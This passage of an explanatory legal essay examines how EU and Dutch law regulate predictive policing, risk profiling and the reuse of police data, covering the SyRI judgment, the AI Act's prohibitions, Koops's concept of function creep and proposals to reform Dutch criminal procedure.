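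She draws on David Heald, a scholar of public-sector accounting, to distinguish nominal transparency from effective transparency, which requires somebody able to understand and use the information. She accepts that telling people in real time could ruin an investigation. The paper deliberately does not say what an explanation should contain, although its content affects what a person can challenge. Suppose the authorities tell a man that he scored highly because of his garages. He can show that he has only one, but he cannot show that garages are a bad predictor of fraud unless he sees how the model performed on other people. An independent auditor with access to the data may help him more with that than a letter explaining his score.

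### What Article 11 covers

The main European rule on automated police decisions is Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive. It prohibits a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affects them. National law can allow such decisions if it provides appropriate safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. These decisions may not be based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, religion or health, without suitable protective measures. Article 11 also forbids profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of those data.

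The word "solely" excludes a great deal from Article 11, because in most policing systems an officer or analyst looks at the output before anyone acts. The article does not specify how closely they must look. It also concerns decisions about individuals, and van Schendel doubted whether sending more patrols to a square on the Crime Anticipation System's map would count, even though it affects everybody who lives there. The directive mentions a right to an explanation only in its recitals, the introductory text that guides interpretation but is not binding.

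Lynskey was similarly pessimistic in *Criminal justice profiling and EU data protection law*. She called the protection against predictive policing "at best, precarious", partly because it is uncertain whether data protection rules apply to these technologies.

The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed one of the gaps in December 2023, when it held in *SCHUFA* that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The ruling concerned the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which does not govern police work, but the same reasoning could apply to a police score that officers nearly always follow.

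### The 2024 dissertation

Van Schendel received her doctorate from Tilburg in March 2024. In her dissertation, she examines how European data protection law, European non-discrimination law and Dutch criminal procedure together regulate risk profiling by law enforcement, and whether they adequately protect the fundamental rights of the people profiled. Her study was new in covering all three fields, which is important because a gap in one matters less if another covers it.

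She found problems in each. The law often protects individuals when the harm falls on groups, and the legal status of a risk profile is unclear. Discrimination is hard to establish because a complex analysis can produce new characteristics that legislators never considered. Criminal procedure leaves many aspects of collecting and analysing data unregulated, which reflects the Code of Criminal Procedure's focus on how the police obtain data.

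Her recommendations fall into four groups:

- better regulation of oversight;
- specific rules on "contextuality";
- more regulation of data analysis itself;
- rules on profiling that look beyond the individual to groups.

"Contextuality" presumably refers to the settings in which data arose and in which somebody uses a profile. A record of missed appointments, for instance, means one thing to a welfare office and may mean something else to a detective. She ties the groups together with what she calls practical alignment, meaning that the authorities and fields of law have to fit together in practice. This is sensible but demanding, because the data protection authority, the prosecution service and the courts would all have to examine the same profile, and at present none of them is responsible for the whole of it.

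Van Schendel has since moved to Erasmus University Rotterdam, where she is an assistant professor of data protection and cybersecurity. Her work there includes a 2024 article with Wouter Scherpenisse on private companies' role in criminal justice AI, and talks on gaps in the Law Enforcement Directive and the EU's AI Act.

### The SyRI judgment

The court case that van Schendel described as pending in 2019 ended on 5 February 2020, when the Hague District Court held that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights and declared that it had no binding effect. The government did not appeal.

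The court's decision rested largely on SyRI's secrecy. The state described the system as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, and said that revealing the indicators would let people adjust their behaviour. The court said it could not check this description because the state had disclosed neither the model nor the indicators. Without them, it also could not tell whether the system linked people on the basis of bias, such as bias about low income or a migration background. Nor could it see how people could defend themselves against a risk report, which they heard about only if they asked or an investigation followed.

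The court also objected that no independent body reviewed a project as a whole beforehand. Each participating agency judged only whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group advised the minister, but its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

Van Schendel had identified transparency as the weak point of such systems. The judgment supports her view but gives less support to a personal right to an explanation. The court refused to order the state to disclose the models and pointed the claimants to the administrative courts. It also left open the possibility of some secrecy if other legal safeguards compensate for it. It did not decide whether SyRI violated the right to a fair trial or the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

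Lammerant and De Hert see the ruling as more mixed. The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud was a pressing social need, did not require the state to prove beforehand that SyRI worked, and said that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. It declined to apply the case law on mass surveillance directly, because SyRI used listed categories of existing data. A new SyRI with published indicators and an independent reviewer might therefore survive a court challenge, even if no concrete fact gave reason to suspect anyone in the neighbourhood.

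### The AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offence "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The law firm Wiggin cites an example from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines on the prohibitions, a police system that predicts crime only from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

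The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. Lammerant and De Hert asked for something similar in 2016, but under this exclusion the facts need to support only the human's assessment, and the software can still add a statistical score. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* lists further exclusions, including predictions about places, companies and administrative offences. Much of what SyRI did would probably fall outside the ban, since many benefit violations are administrative. The Crime Anticipation System would too, as long as it predicts only places. *Prohibited AI surveillance practices*, a legal analysis of the Act, calls the prohibitions partial.

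Systems that help humans assess a person's risk of offending count as "high-risk" instead. Their developers and users must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. This is much closer to van Schendel's 2019 proposal than anything in the Law Enforcement Directive. However, national or EU law may restrict that right, and police systems are listed in a non-public part of the EU's register, so people may again not know that there is a system to ask about.

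These duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.

OXREC, a statistical tool that Dutch probation officers have used to estimate reoffending, is a practical test of these categories. Researchers first built it on data about released prisoners in Sweden. Besides criminal history, its inputs include income and neighbourhood deprivation, the kind of proxies van Schendel warned about. The tool looks more like a high-risk system than a prohibited one because a probation officer combines the score with an assessment of a convicted person, though that classification assumes the officer is willing to depart from the score.

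### Should the police predict places?

Whether the AI Act was right to leave out predictive maps depends partly on how the police use them. Strikwerda (2020), in *Predictive policing*, set out the risks of SyRI and the Crime Anticipation System but recommended using predictive policing more widely. She would use it both to deploy officers and to direct "problem-oriented" responses to the right people and places. For example, if bicycles keep disappearing near a station, the city could install a guarded bicycle park. This doesn't require stopping residents, and a wrong prediction would mainly waste money.

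The proposal is attractive when applied to places, where a false positive harms nobody in particular, but riskier when applied to people, since an unwanted visit from a youth worker can single out a family. A forecast based on correlations also does not explain why crime happens in a square, and a problem-oriented response depends on that explanation. Marc Schuilenburg, professor of digital surveillance at Erasmus, is more sceptical about prediction itself. "Human behaviour is not as predictable as people think", he argues in Erasmus School of Law's *The limits of predictive policing*.

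Amnesty International (2026) adds that an accurate prediction does not by itself make a policy effective. The Dutch Police Academy's 2017 evaluation of pilots with the Crime Anticipation System partly supports this, as it found no clear effect on crime. An accurate map of where the next burglary will happen can still be of little use if the officers who receive it only drive past more often.

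## Function creep and the reuse of police data since 2021

SyRI used tax, housing and benefit records that public bodies had collected for their own work, and predictive policing likewise depends on old crime reports. Critics often call such reuse function creep. Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications use the term every year, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself.

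"Function creep" usually means that a system has gradually expanded beyond its original purpose. Koops argues that this definition doesn't explain why the expansion is a problem or why anyone would call it creep. "Creep" can suggest slowness, invisibility, stealth or uncanniness. These are different complaints, since slow change is rarely objectionable in itself, whereas stealth usually is.

### The definition

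Koops defines function creep as a change to the "proper activity" of a data-processing system, where the change is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

A system's proper activity is what it is supposed to do. If the police double the number of records in a database or buy faster servers, that activity stays the same. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does, even if each step looked small. It is imperceptibly transformative when people don't recognise this at the time. Such a change is contestable because people had good grounds to debate it but never did.

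In an earlier version of the paper, Koops used this lack of recognition to separate function creep from innovation. Suppose a police chief announces that cameras bought to measure traffic will now also track suspects. This is innovation, because everybody can debate the new use. If the same change arrives unnoticed in a routine software update, it is function creep, though it may still prove justified once people have discussed it.

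Koops places function creep among several older concepts. Two from the philosophy of technology are "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to fit the tools they have, and "self-augmentation", in which technology creates the conditions for more technology. Another is the ratchet effect, which makes a power easy to extend and hard to withdraw.

Slippery-slope arguments resemble accusations of function creep, but they are predictions. Someone who opposes a DNA database of murderers because they expect it to hold everyone's profile one day is arguing against a first step that may be harmless. An accusation of function creep usually concerns a step that somebody has already taken, and it can be correct even if no further step follows.

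Koops uses argumentation theory to explain what people do when they allege function creep. They assert that a change that looked like more of the same was a change in kind, and they demand the debate that should have taken place. This puts pressure on whoever runs the system to justify it. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz reports that Koops wants regular assessments of how a system functions. If creep has occurred, those responsible should argue why the change fits the system's purpose and, where needed, make it more acceptable, for instance by limiting functions that infringe privacy.

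### A DNA database as a test case

Police DNA databases are often criticised for function creep. In *Reassembling surveillance creep*, Bøge and Lauritsen discuss the Danish database, which has grown over the years and which police across the EU can now search.

Growth alone does not meet Koops's definition of function creep. If the police compare crime-scene traces with a database of known offenders' DNA profiles, adding more offenders does not change the activity. Searching the database for partial matches is a much better candidate, because it can lead to relatives of people on file. The database then helps to identify people who have never given a sample and whom no legislator chose to include.

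Cross-border searching is harder to classify. If the database's proper activity is "matching DNA to solve crimes", a search by a foreign force falls within it. If it is "helping the Danish police solve crimes in Denmark", the database's activity changed when it became part of a European network. Both descriptions are reasonable, and the definition gives no rule for choosing between them.

It is also unclear who has to overlook the change. European governments negotiated the exchange of DNA data openly, so police lawyers knew about it, but many of the people on file probably did not. A legislature can also vote publicly on each extension without ever considering their combined effect. Koops's definition seems to fit this last case best, though an official could fairly reply that nobody hid anything.

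Bøge and Lauritsen note that many people think surveillance technology spreads by a logic of its own, while other researchers attribute its spread to inventive users. If inventive users are the cause, regular audits of what officers do with a database will probably catch more new uses than restrictions built into its original design.

### Criticism and looser uses

Kornweitz objects that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed, so function creep is how these systems normally work. On this view, treating it as an exception suggests that designers have more control than they do. Koops can accept much of this, since his definition doesn't require function creep to be rare. Kornweitz's other point, that dominant interests usually decide what a system's proper purpose is, is more troublesome for him. For a police database, those interests are mostly the police and the ministry.

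Koops also offers a counterexample that his definition doesn't cover. The UN World Food Programme keeps biometric data on people who receive aid. When it announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company with ties to the intelligence sector, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government might suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The system's activity had not changed, yet the workers were in danger because of what people thought it might do. But broadening the definition to cover every feared use would make function creep hard to distinguish from a slippery slope.

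*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep does not explain how a system can keep the same overall role while drifting towards one orientation, such as controlling people more than supporting them. This is a fair criticism of the common idea of function creep as outward expansion. Koops's wording is broader, and could well cover a drift from support to control as a transformative change in what a system does.

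Some research still uses the term "function creep" more loosely. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (2026) examines the records of 104 New Jersey residents and applies the term to companies that turn criminal justice data into background reports and risk scores for profit. It documents incorrect, misleading and unknowable data. These harms would be just as serious if everyone had noticed the new use.

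*Judicial review of algorithmic administrative systems* (2026) proposes a test for courts that defines function creep as redeploying data or tools without clear legal authority or safeguards. Judges would find this test easier to apply than Koops's definition because they are used to deciding what a statute permits. But it would catch less where a broadly worded statute already allows the new use, and Dutch police law has several such provisions.

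### Why the law makes reuse easy

The main legal restraint on reuse is purpose limitation, the rule that data gathered for one purpose may be used for another only where the law allows it. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, the police may use data for a different law-enforcement purpose if the law authorises this and the use is necessary and proportionate. *The principle of purpose limitation in data-driven policing* describes an inherent tension, because the principle is supposed to limit the combination and reuse of data, and being able to combine and reuse data is one of the main reasons police forces adopt data-driven methods.

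Articles 8 to 13 of the Police Data Act list the grounds on which the police may process data, including daily police work, a specific investigation and intelligence. In *De bescherming van algoritmische groepen bij profilering en datagedreven politiewerk* ("Protecting algorithmic groups in profiling and data-driven policing"), Schermer and Galič (2023) argue that these broad grounds set few concrete limits, and that data collected for one task can usually serve another. For example, officers may use material from an investigation in their daily work, or use what victims and witnesses told them to investigate those same people as suspects.

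In December 2022, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a similar situation in a Bulgarian case, in which the authorities first recorded a man as a victim and later accused him. It held that the prosecution was a new purpose, which the directive permits if its conditions are met.

Schermer and Galič also found no integrated rules on profiling. The Police Data Act mostly describes what the police may not do, such as make fully automated decisions. Part of a model's training data may be anonymised, which puts that part outside data protection law. Criminal procedure limits profiling in one way, because a match with a profile is normally not enough to make someone a suspect. Officers need additional observations, but they often start observing a person only because of the match.

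The Koops committee traced part of the problem to the different starting points of the two laws. The Code of Criminal Procedure puts the protection of citizens first, while the Police Data Act emphasises effective and efficient use of data. Reuse also gets a lighter check than collection. An authorised police official decides whether colleagues may reuse the data, and a data protection officer and the data protection authority supervise from a distance.

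The Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy (WRR), which advises the government on long-term questions, had pointed out this imbalance in its 2016 report *Big Data in een vrije en veilige samenleving* ("Big data in a free and secure society"). The council argued that legal safeguards mostly cover the collection of data and are much weaker during analysis and use. The committee agreed, and questioned whether the Police Data Act alone could regulate substantial automated analysis.

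### Designing the two sets of rules together

In Recommendation 2 of its report, the committee says legislators should design the rules on collecting and using data together. Both activities intrude on privacy, and how strict the rules on one must be depends on the rules on the other. The law should make collection harder if analysts may later combine data freely, because each item can then have greater consequences, but it can allow the police to collect more if it tightly restricts use.

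The Dutch law on number-plate cameras, in force since 2019, shows how the second arrangement can work. It let the police record every car that passed certain cameras and keep the records for 28 days, but investigators could consult the data only for serious offences or to find a fugitive, and only on a prosecutor's order.

Such arrangements can fail because a later legislature can relax the limits on use while the cameras and stored data remain. Each relaxation may look modest, but the original justification for collecting so much data then disappears without anyone repealing it. This is close to what Koops called function creep three years later. Joint design therefore has to include a way to reconsider collection whenever the rules on use change.

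The committee could not draft such a scheme itself, because the minister had asked it only about collection. It took the existing Police Data Act as given and designed its proposals to fit it.

### More judges or less privacy

Even the safeguards on collection may not last. Under the committee's test, the more revealing the expected picture of someone's private life, the higher the authority that must make the decision. But data are becoming more plentiful and easier to combine, so ordinary investigations will cross the test's thresholds more often, even when the police use powers that once revealed little.

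The committee called the result a "duivels dilemma" (devil's dilemma). If the law keeps the same level of protection, investigating judges will have to approve steps in a large share of investigations. The country would need many more judges, and their role might shift back towards directing investigations. If the law instead keeps the judge for exceptional cases, the threshold must keep rising. Investigations would then have to reveal more and more about someone's life before a judge became involved, and privacy would gradually erode. The committee rejected both outcomes. In recommendation 4, it said that prior authorisation could work in the shorter term, with extra staff where necessary, but advised the legislator to revise the system in the medium or long term.

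Later review can partly make up for this, but many cases never reach a trial judge, and people who are not suspects struggle to get any judge to examine what the police did with their data. The committee therefore asked the legislator to consider an external supervisor for both collection and processing. It preferred a body further from the justice ministry than the existing inspectorate, and pointed to an earlier proposal for a commission like the one that oversees the intelligence services.

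For phone searches, the courts have since chosen the first side of the dilemma. Under *Landeck* and the Dutch Supreme Court's 2025 ruling, an investigating judge must authorise every search that is more than a limited intrusion. This protects people at the moment of the search, but much less when an analyst runs the copied data through a new program two years later. Appointing more judges would therefore not by itself close the gap that the WRR identified.

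### A more flexible code

In *Naar een strafvordering 2030 and beyond* ("Towards criminal procedure in 2030 and beyond"), Stevens and Koops (2021) examined how a code can keep up with technology. They expected the New Code to be out of date within ten years, and probably already on the day it took effect.

They blamed its level of detail. The draft they examined even contained a power to order someone to take off "one or both shoes". It let investigators order a suspect to write a text for handwriting comparison, but its wording excluded typing one so that software could recognise the person's keystrokes. Specific wording had caused trouble before, when people began sending faxes over telephone lines and the Dutch wiretapping provision referred only to "telephone conversations".

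The draft left room for new methods that intrude only slightly on privacy. But according to Stevens and Koops, investigators mostly need flexibility for more intrusive methods, and they already find it by stretching existing powers. In one case, investigators used the wiretapping power to read WhatsApp messages arriving on a seized phone.

Stevens and Koops proposed several "safety valves":

- more abstract powers in the Code, with details in lower regulations that the government can change faster;
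- lists that end with words such as "or comparable means", so that courts can assess unforeseen methods;
- wider use of the committee's test, possibly as a general standard for all investigation powers;
- a catch-all power for methods the Code does not clearly regulate, under strict conditions and with the investigating judge's permission.

They wanted the Supreme Court to rule quickly on uses of the catch-all power, preferably through preliminary questions from lower courts.

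The third proposal could narrow the gap between collection and use. In their example, deep learning might one day produce an accurate psychological profile from a suspect's public posts. If the law fixes the level of authorisation for copying posts, that level stays the same however revealing the analysis becomes. A general test would require a higher authority once the police could foresee such a profile. But it would cover only analysis that the police expect when they collect the data, and it would send still more requests to the investigating judge, which would worsen the first side of the committee's dilemma.

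The catch-all power is harder to defend, because a power for unforeseen methods is hard to reconcile with the foreseeability that the European Convention on Human Rights requires. Stevens and Koops accepted that parliament's role in a more open code would need serious debate, and they doubted whether their changes were politically feasible so late in the process.

### Proposals and legislation up to 2026

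Fedorova, te Molder and colleagues (2022) directly addressed the use of data in *Strafvorderlijke gegevensverwerking* ("Data processing in criminal procedure"), a study commissioned by the WODC, the justice ministry's research centre. Their examples were the millions of messages that police had obtained from encrypted services such as Ennetcom, EncroChat and Sky Global. They concluded that the legal framework was poorly equipped for data on this scale. Later use of the data can intrude on privacy again, and the relationship between the Code of Criminal Procedure and the Police Data Act is not entirely clear.

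They looked for alternatives in Germany, Belgium and Norway, and in the Dutch Intelligence and Security Services Act 2017, which regulates both the collection and further processing of data. They recommended adding an explicit framework for data processing to the Code and appointing an independent supervisor to oversee how investigators process personal data. Both proposals go further than those of the Koops committee, which had mostly asked the legislator to think about these subjects.

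In their study of European Court of Human Rights case law, Hirsch Ballin and Galič stressed the need for "end-to-end safeguards", which protect people from the first decision to collect data through to its storage, use and deletion. A judge's warrant at the start covers only part of this process.

The New Code has not brought the two regimes together. Schermer and Custers (2024) criticised a "harde knip" (hard cut) between the bill and the Police Data Act in *Modernisering strafvordering en de bescherming van persoonsgegevens in het opsporingsonderzoek* ("Modernising criminal procedure and the protection of personal data in criminal investigations"). They argued for integrated safeguards, much as the committee had six years earlier.

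The cut was partly deliberate. While preparing the New Code, the government planned a separate data-processing act to replace the Police Data Act and take over the rules on use scattered through the old Code, so it left those rules out of the main bill. WODC's *De verwerking van politiegegevens in vijf Europese landen* ("Processing police data in five European countries") compared foreign legislation as input for the revision.

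No replacement for the Police Data Act seems to have become law by December 2026. The New Code appears to contain no general regime for analysing data the police already hold, though supplementary legislation could still add one before the Code takes effect. For now, an analyst who wants to run old investigation files through a new program relies mainly on the broad grounds in the Police Data Act, and an official in the same organisation is the first to check the plan.
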